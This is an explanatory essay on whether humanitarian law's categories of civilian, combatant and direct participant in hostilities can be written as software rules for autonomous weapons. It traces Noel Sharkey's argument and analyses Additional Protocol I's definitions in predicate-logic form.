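# Vague legal categories and the encoding of humanitarian law in software

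## The rules of war, the software, and the claim that one cannot be written into the other

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight it. Its best-known texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded and sick soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war, and civilians in the hands of an enemy. Most of the written rules on whom an army may attack came later, in Additional Protocol I, a treaty for international conflicts. It was adopted on 8 June 1977 and entered into force on 7 December 1978, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which publishes the official text in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States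 has signed but not ratified it, and Israel and India have not signed.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For its attacks to be lawful, either the people who deploy it must ensure this beforehand, or its software must apply the rules as it operates. Since the late 2000s Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has argued that software cannot apply them. Some of his reasons concern cameras and reasoning power. He also argues that the law's central word, "civilian", has no definition that a programmer could use.

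### Three rules for attacks

The ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) sets out three rules for the conduct of attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. They are also customary law, so they bind states that have not joined the Protocol.

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51 of the Protocol, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". The article also forbids any method or means of combat that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, as quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Older writing on robots, including Sharkey's, usually calls this rule "discrimination". According to the ICRC's online casebook, distinction is the cornerstone of humanitarian law, and if the only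 acceptable aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military potential, the law has to define who belongs to that potential.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

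### Turning a rule into a program

Encoding a rule means writing it so that a computer can apply it without a person to interpret it. The rule needs conditions that are either true or false. Programmers and logicians call such a condition a predicate and write it, for example, as civilian(x), where x stands for whichever person is in view. The rule also needs inputs from sensors or people, and an output, which here is a signal that either lets the weapon fire or stops it.

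Some legal summaries are already close to this form. CCDCOE's *Attacks against persons*, a page in an online legal toolkit from a NATO-accredited research centre, gives the conditions under which an attack on a person is lawful. With the predicates named, they come to roughly this:

> An attack on x is lawful if (combatant(x) or participating(x)) and (no civilian harm is expected, or the expected harm is not excessive).

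Here participating(x) means that x is a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, who loses protection for as long as that lasts. The full law adds further conditions, such as the rule against shooting a combatant who has surrendered, but these could be added to the same formula. A computer can easily process the "and" and the "or"; the difficulty is in determining whether each predicate is true of the figure in front of the camera.

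Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, makes the point with a much shorter rule, "if civilian, do not shoot". Any programmer can write that rule, but the machine then needs a value for the predicate civilian(x), which can come from one of three sources. Another rule may define the predicate in terms of further predicates. A sensor may supply measurements that a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, turns into an answer. Or a person may enter the value by hand, as when an officer marks a building on a map as a hospital before the mission starts. Because a chain of definitions has to end, every encoded rule ultimately depends on measurements or human entries.

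Weapons that run on such rules have existed for years. The Israeli Harpy, which Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes as a weak form of discrimination, loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal. It looks the signal up in a database and dives on the radar if the signal is not a friendly one. The rule can be written as "if radar(x) and not friendly(x), attack x". Both predicates are sharp enough for the machine to evaluate, but neither is a legal category, and the Harpy cannot determine whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

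Sharkey's 2009 article gives a second example, the BLU-108 submunition, which drifts down by parachute and throws out four warheads that search for hot objects of a certain height profile. These criteria pick out military vehicles quite well over a column of tanks, but over a town they would pick out buses, cars and lorries. Heat and height are proxies here, meaning measurable features that stand in for a legal property. Sharkey writes that only the accurate targeting judgement of a human keeps the BLU-108 within the law.

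### What people call vagueness

Critics who say the law is too vague to program may mean any of several problems, and solving one may not help with another.

In the strict sense, a term is vague if it has borderline cases that no further fact about the case would settle. A man with a few hairs may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after someone counts the hairs. Legal terms can be vague in the same way. Diakonia's *Principle of distinction*, a guide from a Swedish development organisation, lists the tests for direct participation in hostilities, one of which requires a direct causal link between a person's act and the harm likely to follow. Carrying shells to a gun that is firing passes this test, while growing the wheat that feeds the gunners fails it. Two lawyers could know all the facts about an act between these extremes and still disagree about whether it passes.

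Open texture, by contrast, is the possibility that a case will arise that a word's makers did not foresee, however well they defined it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in his essay "Verifiability" (1945). His example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. People use the word "cat" without hesitation today, but our use of it doesn't settle whether such an animal is a cat. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, applied the idea to law, and his example of a rule against vehicles in a park, from a 1958 article, has been the standard one ever since. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the settled cases the core of the rule and the unsettled ones its penumbra.

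Roller skates existed when Hart wrote, so they are ordinary borderline cases, and his example conflates such cases with open texture. A delivery drone hovering a metre above the lawn would be an example of open texture in Waismann's sense. The same problem arises in IHL with the word "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The drafters of 1977 were thinking of shells and bombs, and had no reason to consider whether an operation that wipes a power company's data is an act of violence.

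The word "excessive" in the rule of proportionality is evaluative. Two officers can agree on how many civilians an attack on a bridge will probably kill and on how much the bridge matters to the enemy, yet disagree about whether the deaths would be excessive. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka finds the same problem in the moral principle of proportionality, which he discusses rather than the treaty. He doubts that any simple condition could be applied mechanically, partly because the facts are hard to establish and partly because different formulations of the principle give different verdicts on agreed facts.

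Sharkey says the treaty's phrase "is not a specification", and asks what metric could weigh the value of killing an insurgent against the lives of children. In 2012 he split the problem into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is choosing the munition that does least harm, and US forces already had software for that, known as bugsplat. He gives the example of a strike near a school with 200 children, where one bomb might kill fifty of them and another would kill them all. The hard part is deciding whether to strike at all, which he says requires a qualitative and subjective human decision.

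The law defines some terms by exclusion. In tax law, a "non-resident" is anyone who fails the test for residence, and non-residents need not have anything else in common. Similarly, Additional Protocol I defines a "civilian", in outline, as anyone who does not belong to certain listed categories of fighters. Such a definition is as precise or as vague as the categories it excludes.

Last, a property may be precise but impossible to see. Article 77 of the Protocol forbids states to recruit children under fifteen into their armed forces. A date of birth determines whether someone is under fifteen, but a camera cannot detect it, so a program that guesses ages from images uses appearance as a proxy. If a machine cannot tell a boy of fourteen from one of sixteen, the problem is a lack of evidence, which redrafting the article would not fix.

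One person can raise several of these difficulties at once. A man in jeans who walks towards a checkpoint with a bag may be an enlisted soldier out of uniform, in which case the law is clear but his status is hidden. He may instead be a villager who occasionally carries messages for fighters, and even an observer who knew his whole life story might hesitate over how to classify him. More sensors would help identify the soldier, but somebody has to decide which legal category covers the messenger.

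### How Sharkey's argument took shape

Sharkey's case did not at first include the argument from definition. In *Automated Killers and the Computing Profession*, published in November, Sharkey (2007) warned computer scientists that the military had used their research to make killing machines, and pointed to the armed robot border guards of South Korea and Israel. His winter 2008 article in the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, raised more specific objections. He argued that autonomous robots would stand outside the chain of command, that they could not reliably tell combatants from non-combatants, and that no quantitative measure existed from which a robot could work out disproportionate suffering. His example was a robot in a war zone that shoots a child when she points her ice cream at it to share. The example describes a failure of recognition,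 and the article does not mention the definition of a civilian.

The press notice for Sharkey's talk that February at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, did not either. In *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), he traced the problem to "very limited sensing capability", which meant no one could guarantee that a robot would tell combatants from innocents. That summer, in *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, Sharkey (2008) reviewed the published US military plans and questioned whether artificial intelligence could distinguish combatants from innocents.

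The new argument seems to have first appeared that December in *Science*. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, Sharkey (2008) wrote that computer programs "require a clear definition of a noncombatant, but none is available". He supported this with one sentence on the treaties, saying that the Geneva Convention suggests common sense and that the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. He misdated the Convention to 1944, repeated the error in 2009, and had corrected it by 2010. In the same short paragraph, he added that sensors would be inadequate even if a definition existed, and that no inference system could handle the huge number of circumstances in which lethal force is wrong. The paragraph therefore contains all three of the obstacles he later numbered.

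The 2009 article introduced the argument's working example, "if civilian, do not shoot", and called what was missing a specification of "civilianess". It also quoted in full the Protocol's article on who is a civilian. It conceded that robots might raise problems not much different from those of ordinary bombardment in a conventional war where every combatant wore the same clearly marked uniform or, better still, a radio tag. He worried about insurgency, where a soldier has to read intentions from slight cues, and mentioned children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

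In *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots*, an interview from the next year, Sharkey (2010) said that nobody wrote the Geneva Conventions with programming in mind, and that turning them into "if then rules" would take considerable interpretation. He doubted that a rule such as "if combatant then fire" could ever be complete, because the exceptions are very many and perhaps infinite. He had read reports of troops who let insurgents pass with a coffin and took off their helmets as a mark of respect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who was designing software to keep armed robots within the law, had bet him a pint of beer that machines would be able to tell combatants from civilians within twenty-five years.

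The argument that software cannot apply law that relies on common sense assumes that computers have none, which a critic could dispute. Sharkey (2011) asserts in *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* that "computers have no common sense".

The 2012 article, which appeared in the ICRC's own journal, then set the three obstacles side by side as separate things that robots lack.

The first is sensing. Cameras, infrared, sonar, lasers and similar sensors may establish that something is a human being, but not much else. Laboratory systems of the time could recognise still faces, but Sharkey doubted they would work on moving people or from the air. He noted that British teenagers evaded surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

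The second is definition. Sharkey compares writing a program to writing a knitting pattern or a recipe, because the author has to specify every element in enough detail for the computer to operate on it. Nobody can do this for "civilian", because no adequate definition exists to translate into code. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey 2012), a book chapter, makes the same case at greater length and asks for a "precise" definition, where the 2009 article had asked for a "clear" one.

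The third is common-sense reasoning and what he calls battlefield awareness. Even a robot whose sensors could separate civilians from soldiers in uniform would lack it. He allows that machines may achieve some limited visual discrimination in narrow settings within fifty years, but he suspects that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computing would suffice. He grants in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind.

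It is easy to confuse the obstacles, and the texts sometimes do. A perfect camera would solve the problem of sensing but not the problem of definition, since a flawless picture of a man with a bag does not contain the meaning of "civilian". Nor would a perfect definition help a robot that saw only warm shapes. The articles also use common sense in two ways. In 2011 it is what a soldier uses to decide who counts as a civilian where the law gives no precise definition. In the examples of the coffin and the helmets, it tells soldiers when to hold their fire against people whom the law would allow them to shoot. Sharkey makes this second use explicit in the 2011 piece, writing that even with a precise definition and good sensors it would not be appropriate to kill enemy combatants in all circumstances. That point is about mercy and good sense in using a lawful power, and it would hold even if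 every treaty defined its terms perfectly.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential call for a ban, argued that the rules of IHL can involve subjective decisions, and that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant requires understanding people's intentions, which a robot could not do. This argument is close to Sharkey's third obstacle and does not use his second.

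Sharkey restated much of his case in May 2013 in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, written with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University. Sharkey and Suchman (2013) call the missing definition the "more basic problem". Sharkey had written in 2012 that nobody could translate the definition into computer code, but the 2013 article changes "computer code" to "a recognition algorithm". A recognition algorithm picks out instances from sensor data, so the new phrase links definition to sensing more closely than the numbered list did. The article also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who observes that rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, often look vague to the soldiers who must follow them.

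### The argument in numbered premises

Taken apart from sensing, and put in order, the definitional argument runs as follows.

1. A computer carries out only procedures that someone has specified in full.
2. A computer that is to apply the rule of distinction therefore needs a definition of "civilian" specified to that standard.
3. The law contains no such definition. The Geneva Convention of 1949 calls for common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only negatively, as someone who is not a combatant.
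4. Machines lack the common sense with which a soldier fills the gap.

From these it follows that a computer cannot apply the rule of distinction.

Sharkey never states the argument in this form, and some premises match his texts more closely than others. For premise 1, he usually writes that a computer can compute any procedure that a programmer can write down, which does not state a limit on what computers can do. He introduces the limit with the knitting pattern in 2012 and the demand to specify every element. Premise 2 is the step from the rule "if civilian, do not shoot" to the need for a definition of "civilian"; in 2009 he says that the rule would be fine "if and only if" the computer could get that definition. Premise 3 combines two claims about two treaties, which readers can check against the treaty texts. He states premise 4 most plainly in the single line of 2011 and leaves it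 implicit in most of the other versions.

The strength of the conclusion varies too. In *Science*, the conclusion is that no computational system can currently tell combatants from innocents at close quarters. By 2012, the warning is that we cannot rely on machines ever doing so as well as human soldiers. Premises 1 and 2, if true, apply to any computer at any date, and they would support the stronger conclusion. The other two could become false. A diplomatic conference could change premise 3 by adopting a new definition of "civilian", and premise 4 describes what machines could do when Sharkey wrote it.

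## Civilian: a category defined by what a person is not

Premise 3 of Sharkey's argument is a claim about treaty texts, so it can be checked against them. The negative definition he refers to is in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I. The official text, the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, defines a civilian as anyone outside certain categories described in two other articles. One is Article 4A of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which lists who becomes a prisoner of war on capture. Article 50 refers to four of its six entries. The other is Article 43 of the Protocol, which describes the armed forces of a party to a conflict.

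The four entries from Article 4A are, in outline:

- 4A(1): members of a party's armed forces, including militias and volunteer corps that form part of them.
- 4A(2): members of other militias and of organised resistance movements that belong to a party, provided the group has a responsible commander, wears a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carries its arms openly and follows the laws of war.
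- 4A(3): members of regular armed forces who serve a government that the enemy does not recognise.
- 4A(6): inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms as the enemy approaches, before they have had time to form regular units, provided they carry their arms openly and respect the laws of war. Lawyers call such a rising a levée en masse.

Article 43 is shorter and broader. It defines a party's armed forces as all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party for the conduct of its subordinates, even if the enemy does not recognise the party's government.

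Article 50 leaves out 4A(4), which covers people who accompany an army without belonging to it, such as war correspondents and supply contractors, and 4A(5), which covers the crews of merchant ships and civil aircraft. These people are civilians, even though they become prisoners of war if captured. If a programmer treated everyone with a right to prisoner-of-war status as a non-civilian, the software would wrongly classify war correspondents as lawful targets.

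### The definition as a rule

Transcribed entry by entry, the definition has six conditions:

> civilian(x) if person(x) and not 4A1(x) and not 4A2(x) and not 4A3(x) and not 4A6(x) and not art43(x)

The condition person(x) has to be there, because a goat or a parked lorry also belongs to none of the listed categories. The rest can be shortened. Regular soldiers, soldiers of an unrecognised government and members of a militia under responsible command all belong to forces that Article 43 describes anyway. Only the levée en masse, which has no organisation, falls outside that article. With member(x) for membership of armed forces in the sense of Article 43, the rule becomes:

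> civilian(x) if person(x) and not member(x) and not levee(x)

The ICRC's *Civilian person*, an entry in its online casebook, gives the same two exclusions for international conflicts.

The shorter rule assumes that a state accepts Article 43. Partisans who fight under an army's orders but wear no distinctive sign fail the test of Article 4A(2) and pass that of Article 43, so whether they count as civilians depends on which treaty is used. A programmer working for the United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, would have to ask which test applies. Richard (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, notes in *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* that forty years after signing the treaty, the United States had never presented a comprehensive official position on it.

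Sharkey's paraphrase, that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant, is nearly right. The exception is medical staff and chaplains. Article 43 makes members of the armed forces combatants, with the right to take a direct part in the fighting, but exempts these two groups. An army medic is therefore neither a civilian nor a combatant. Sharkey's example rule, "if civilian, do not shoot", would not stop a weapon from firing at him, and a program that inferred "combatant" from "not civilian" would list him as a target. The weapon needs a separate predicate:

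> combatant(x) if (member(x) and not medic(x) and not chaplain(x)) or levee(x)

### Computing with a negative

A negative definition is no harder to compute than the categories it excludes. Suppose a program has one procedure that answers yes or no to member(x) for every person, and another that does the same for levee(x). To evaluate civilian(x), it runs both and returns "true" if both answers are no. In computability theory, the complement of a decidable set is decidable. For example, a computer can establish that 97 is prime, meaning that it has no divisor except one and itself, by looking for another divisor and finding none. Sharkey is right that the Protocol defines civilians negatively, but this alone causes a programmer no trouble. His complaint has more force when applied to the positive categories.

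The reasoning about complements needs procedures that can establish both that someone belongs to a category and that he does not, but evidence about soldiers rarely does both. A payroll or a photograph in uniform can establish that a man is a soldier, but hardly anything can establish that he is not. Similarly, in computability theory, for some sets a program can confirm every member but will search for ever on some non-members, and no program can confirm every non-member.

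Logic programming works around the problem with a method called negation as failure. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, treats "not p" as true if it tries every fact and rule it holds and fails to prove p. The computer scientist Keith Clark published the standard analysis of the method in 1978. People reason the same way when they see no 3.15 train in a railway timetable and conclude that there isn't one. The conclusion is safe only if the timetable is complete. Database theorists call this assumption of completeness the closed-world assumption.

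Under the rule for civilian(x), negation as failure means that the program classifies anyone it has no record of as a civilian. Leaving medics aside, "civilian if not combatant" and "combatant if not civilian" divide people the same way in ordinary logic. With negation as failure and an empty database, however, the first rule protects everybody, while the second makes everybody a target because the program cannot prove that anyone is a civilian. Article 50 has the safer form, since it lists the fighters and treats everyone else as a civilian. Its second sentence adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

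Under negation as failure, a program classifies a man as a civilian when it cannot show that he belongs to an armed force, so the conclusion is provisional. If an intelligence officer enters a military payroll that lists him, the program withdraws "civilian", although nothing about the man has changed. The conclusion can also be wrong. A soldier counts as a civilian until someone enters a record of his service, and his own side benefits from the mistake.

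### Five people at the edge of the rule

A corporal on leave who walks to the bakery in jeans is still a member of the armed forces, so the rule returns "not civilian", and the enemy may attack him there if the attack also satisfies the rules on proportionality and precautions. Article 43 does not mention clothing. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, but a combatant captured at any other time keeps his status. No term in the rule is vague when applied to the corporal, and his personnel file would settle the case, but neither the weapon's camera nor a human sniper can see that file.

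Identifying an army medic is also mostly a problem of evidence. The Protocol counts as medical personnel only people whom a party has assigned exclusively to medical work, and that assignment is recorded administratively. Medics also have a visible sign, the red cross or red crescent, though Article 18 requires each party only to "endeavour" to make its medical staff identifiable. The Geneva Conventions let medical staff carry arms to defend themselves and their patients, so a classifier that used "armed" as a proxy for "combatant" would misclassify some medics.

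Police officers are civilians under the rule, even if they carry guns, unless the state has incorporated their force into its armed forces. Article 43 then requires the state to notify the other parties. A program can easily use such a notice, because an officer can enter it by hand once for an entire gendarmerie. But notification is a duty, not a condition of incorporation, so a police force may have joined the armed forces without any notice. A harder case is a police company that takes over a stretch of trench beside the infantry without a decree from the ministry. This case is vague in the strict sense, because two lawyers who had every order and radio log could still disagree about whether the company had become a group under a command responsible to the state.

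A contractor who drives food to a base is a civilian, because 4A(4) is omitted from the list of categories excluded from civilian status. An armed guard who rides with him may not be a civilian if the guard's company takes its orders from a colonel. The company then begins to look like one of the "groups and units" of Article 43, which does not specify how much control the colonel must have. The article also provides that armed forces "shall be subject to an internal disciplinary system" that enforces the law of armed conflict. This can be read as a further test of membership or as a duty of forces that already qualify. An encoder has to choose between these readings, because the choice determines whether members of an undisciplined militia are classified as civilians.

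Calling the guard a mercenary would not help. Article 47 defines a mercenary by six conditions, all of which a person must meet. They include a motive of private gain, pay "substantially in excess" of a soldier's, and not belonging to the armed forces of a party. Because of that last condition, a mercenary is a civilian who is fighting, by the logic of Article 50.

The last person is a villager who takes her hunting rifle to the bridge as enemy tanks approach. Her status depends on several vague conditions: she must act spontaneously, on the approach of the enemy, and before she and her neighbours have had time to form regular units. The tanks might be five kilometres away or fifty. After two days nobody would say that the village had had time to organise, and after two months most people would, but no particular day marks the change. A programmer could make the predicate sharp by writing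 "fourteen days" into the code, but that number would be the programmer's own choice.

For a weapon at the bridge, the number often makes no difference. If the villager belongs to a levée en masse, she is a combatant. If she fails one of the conditions, for example by hiding the rifle under her coat, she is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities and loses her protection for as long as she does so. In either case, the enemy may shoot at her while she is firing. The classification matters that evening, when she is asleep at home, and if the enemy captures her.

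### Is there a third category?

Lawyers call the villager with the hidden rifle an unprivileged belligerent, or unlawful combatant. Both terms mean a person who fights in an international conflict without a combatant's right to do so, and who therefore does not become a prisoner of war if captured. Article 50 makes everyone outside its list a civilian, including her, but some governments and scholars have argued that people like her are neither civilians nor lawful combatants. Most of that dispute has been about a different definition, that of a "protected person" in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949.

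The Fourth Convention is about civilians but contains no definition of the word. Its Article 4 protects people who, in a conflict or occupation, are "in the hands of" a party of which they are not nationals. The article excludes people whom the other three Conventions protect, as well as certain nationals of neutral and allied states. This definition is positive and depends on a relation between two parties:

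> protected(x, P) if in_hands(x, P) and not national(x, P) and no exclusion applies

The definition determines how P, a party to the conflict, must treat people in its power, for instance that it may not torture them. It does not determine whom P may shoot. A farmer behind his own army's lines is not in another party's hands, so he is not a protected person, but he is a civilian whom the enemy may not attack. Software for a weapon therefore needs the test in Article 50, not the one in Article 4 of the Fourth Convention.

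The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia loosened the nationality test for who is a protected person. According to a judgment that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, allegiance decides who is protected, and in conflicts between ethnic groups it may depend more on ethnic identity than on nationality. The judges had good reason, since victims and captors in Bosnia could hold the same passport. But allegiance seems harder to encode in software, because states keep records of nationality and no register lists allegiances.

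Zwanenburg (2025) sorts the positions on this question in *Are "Unprivileged Belligerents" Protected by the Civilians Convention and, If So, How?* The disagreement goes back to the conference that drafted the Conventions, where a Dutch delegate said in July 1949 that the Fourth Convention certainly did not protect civilians who took up arms on the battlefield. A Soviet delegate replied that anyone a captor did not recognise as a prisoner of war would be a fully protected civilian. The issue returned after 2001, when the United States denied the Convention's protection to detainees in Afghanistan and Iraq.

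Zwanenburg rejects the most restrictive view, that the Convention does not protect unprivileged belligerents at all. Article 4 does not exclude them, and Article 5 lets a state withhold some rights from protected persons whom it suspects of hostile activity, which would be pointless if such people had no rights under the Convention. Supporters of the restrictive view cite *Ex parte Quirin*, a US Supreme Court judgment on unlawful combatants, but it dates from 1942, seven years before the Conventions. In 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court declined to recognise a third category besides civilians and combatants. According to Denmark's military manual, "a person is either a civilian or a combatant", but this overlooks military medics, who are neither.

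The only state practice Zwanenburg found on the other side is a Russian manual of 2001, which defines a civilian as a person in the combat area who is not a member of the armed forces and "refrains from any act of hostility". In code, that adds one condition:

> civilian(x) if person(x) and not member(x) and not hostile(x)

The change is easy to program, but it makes a definition of status depend partly on conduct. Under the Protocol, the villager remains a civilian even while she is fighting, and she regains her protection when she stops. The Russian wording leaves it unclear whether firing a single shot permanently ends her civilian status.

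Zwanenburg concludes that unprivileged belligerents who meet the Convention's nationality requirements are protected persons wherever they are, though most of the Convention's detailed protections apply only in occupied territory or to foreigners on a party's own soil. If an invader captures a fighter in her own country before occupying it, she gets little more than a minimum of humane treatment. Her protection therefore depends largely on when the invasion becomes an occupation. Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's 1958 commentary, held that the occupation rules bind even a patrol with no intention of staying. Zwanenburg disagrees, because occupation requires authority over territory and an army cannot carry out many of an occupier's duties without it.

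In its 2025 commentary on the Fourth Convention, the ICRC takes a position on several of these points. According to Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026), the commentary confirms that the definition of protected persons has no geographical limit, and that people who fight without the right to do so remain protected persons if they meet the nationality test. It also treats some of the occupation rules as binding during the invasion, a position closer to Pictet's than to Zwanenburg's. Two ICRC legal advisers had argued for this in the Lieber Institute's *Who Is Protected by the Fourth Geneva Convention?* (2022). They reasoned that an army can obey a prohibition, such as the ban on torture, without controlling the territory, but that the duties of government can apply only once it does.

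The commentary changes little for premise 3. It removes some support for a third category, which helps anyone who wants to encode a two-way division, but it interprets the 1949 Convention, not Article 50. The ICRC plans to revise its commentary on the Protocols next, according to its *Protecting civilians in good faith*. The new commentary is also unclear, according to Just Security, about fighters who lose their civilian status by joining an organised armed group. In conflicts inside a single country, those are the people a weapon would most often have to classify.

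### Conflicts without combatants

Article 50 applies to international conflicts. In a non-international armed conflict, between a state and an armed group or between such groups, the treaties protect civilians but do not define them, and they have no category of combatant. States left out that category because combatants have a right to fight, and no government wishes to give rebels that right. An early draft of Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty for these conflicts, defined civilians, but the diplomatic conference dropped the definition when it shortened the text.

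The ICRC's casebook fills the gap with a definition of the same negative form. A civilian is anyone who is neither a member of the state's armed forces nor a member of an organised armed group:

> civilian(x) if person(x) and not state_forces(x) and not group_member(x)

The logic is still simple, but group_member(x) is hard to evaluate. Although a state's own law determines who is in its army, an insurgent group may have no membership list, and people may join gradually through a cousin or a clan. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which the ICRC adopted after consulting experts for five years, proposes a test for membership. A person is a member if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his ongoing role in the group involves preparing, carrying out or commanding operations that amount to direct participation in hostilities.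 According to the ICRC, he then loses his protection from attack for as long as he is a member, not just while he is fighting.

Melzer's test uses a pattern of behaviour in place of a missing record. A weapon could not apply it to a single image, because a picture of a man with a rifle does not show whether he fights every week or picked the rifle up this morning. Weeks of surveillance might supply that evidence, but some cases would remain unclear after any amount of it. A man who does nothing but plant roadside bombs has a continuous function and a farmer who plants one does not, but a farmer who plants one every few months is a borderline case, even if we have a complete diary of his year. The test also relies on the concept of direct participation, so it inherits that concept's vagueness.

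The United States uses a broader test than Melzer's guidance, according to *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017). Under the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, US forces may attack people who are formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group. Formal signs include a rank or an oath of loyalty. Functional signs include following the group's orders, doing work that a soldier would do in a state's army, and travelling with its members in remote areas. Software could record some of these signs more easily than a continuous combat function, but they are proxies, since a fighter's younger brother or a hostage may also travel with the group.

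The two tests give different answers about a man who cooks full-time for a rebel unit and never touches a weapon. Under Melzer's test he is a civilian, because cooking is not a combat function. Under the American test he can be a member of the group, since a cook in a state's army is a combatant under Article 43. The disagreement is about which test is the law, and it may remain even when everyone agrees on the facts and the case is not borderline under either test. A programmer could encode either test, including its vague boundaries, but could not tell from the treaties which to choose, and two allies using the same drone might have to load different rules.

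Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for the insurgencies that worried Sharkey in 2009 than for a war between states. The Protocol's definition is usable in a war between states, although some of its conditions around militias, contractors and uprisings are vague, and the most common difficulty is finding out who is enlisted. No treaty defines the category for an insurgency, so a state that wants a definition in its software must first adopt a contested test of membership.

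## Direct participation: when a civilian may be attacked

Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I permits soldiers to shoot at the villager with the hidden rifle, because civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Additional Protocol II repeats the rule for conflicts inside a country. The predicate participating(x) represented this exception in the formula for lawful attacks. No treaty defines direct participation, so Sharkey's complaint that the law gives programmers no definition fits this term better than it fits "civilian", for which Article 50 at least supplies a list.

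The ICRC's 2009 Interpretive Guidance comes closest to defining direct participation. It sets out three tests that an act must pass to qualify. The tests do not bind states. The ICRC offers them as its own interpretation of existing law, and the experts it consulted remained divided on several points.

### Three tests for one act

A soldier has his status all day, whatever he is doing. Direct participation is something a person does, and the ICRC applies its tests to one specific act at a time. The predicate therefore needs a time t as well as a person x:

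> participating(x, t) if, at time t, x is engaged in an act a such that harm(a) and direct(a) and nexus(a)

The three conditions can be written out as follows, with italics for the word in each that most needs somebody's judgement:

> harm(a) if a is *likely* to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people or objects that the law protects from attack
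>
> direct(a) if a causes that harm in one causal step, or is an *integral* part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does
>
> nexus(a) if a is specifically *designed* to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another

The first condition is the threshold of harm. The harm must be likely, meaning that one could reasonably expect it, but it doesn't have to happen. Military harm has no minimum size and need not involve violence. The ICRC includes tapping the high command's telephones, clearing the enemy's mines, and guarding captured soldiers so that their comrades cannot free them. An act with no military effect must be likely to cause death, injury or destruction, so cutting off a town's water may be illegal without being direct participation. The ICRC gives no figure for "likely", so any probability in the code would be the programmer's choice, like the fourteen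 days for the village uprising.

A program cannot identify direct causation by counting physical events, because "one causal step" can include several. Pulling a trigger releases a firing pin, which strikes a primer, which ignites the powder, yet nobody doubts that shooting is direct. Distance in time or space doesn't settle the matter either. The ICRC considers laying a mine direct even if the mine explodes months later, and cooking for troops indirect even if the kitchen is under fire. A contribution can also be indirect even if the harm would not have happened without it. An army cannot fight without money, for example, but its financiers take only an indirect part.

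The ICRC means to exclude conduct that merely builds up or maintains a party's capacity to do harm. In most of its examples, an act is direct if nobody else on the same side has to decide anything before the harm follows. That paraphrase does not fit team operations such as drone strikes, where one person flies the aircraft, another marks the target, and others collect data or relay orders. Only a few of them do anything that would cause the harm by itself. The second half of the condition covers the rest, whose acts are integral to the strike. The ICRC does not define "integral" further and explains it mostly by example.

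The third condition, the belligerent nexus, separates fighting from other violence. Bank robbers who shoot at police during a war are not taking part in it, and neither is a man who steals army equipment to sell. Civilians who use necessary force to defend themselves against marauding soldiers are not taking part either. If self-defence counted as participation, soldiers could turn civilians into lawful targets by unlawfully attacking them.

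### When participation starts and stops

The words "for such time as" mean that participation has a beginning and an end. According to the ICRC, it begins with preparation for a specific hostile act. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew will choose the target in flight, but moving the same bombs to a storehouse for unspecified later use does not. The journeys to and from the attack also count, and the return ends when the fighter has put away or hidden his weapon and turned to something else. An attacker who works through a computer network makes no journey, so only the attack and its immediate preparation count.

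A program can easily store such an interval, but it is harder to tell from the air when the interval ends, because a man walking home with a spade may have been burying a mine or planting potatoes.

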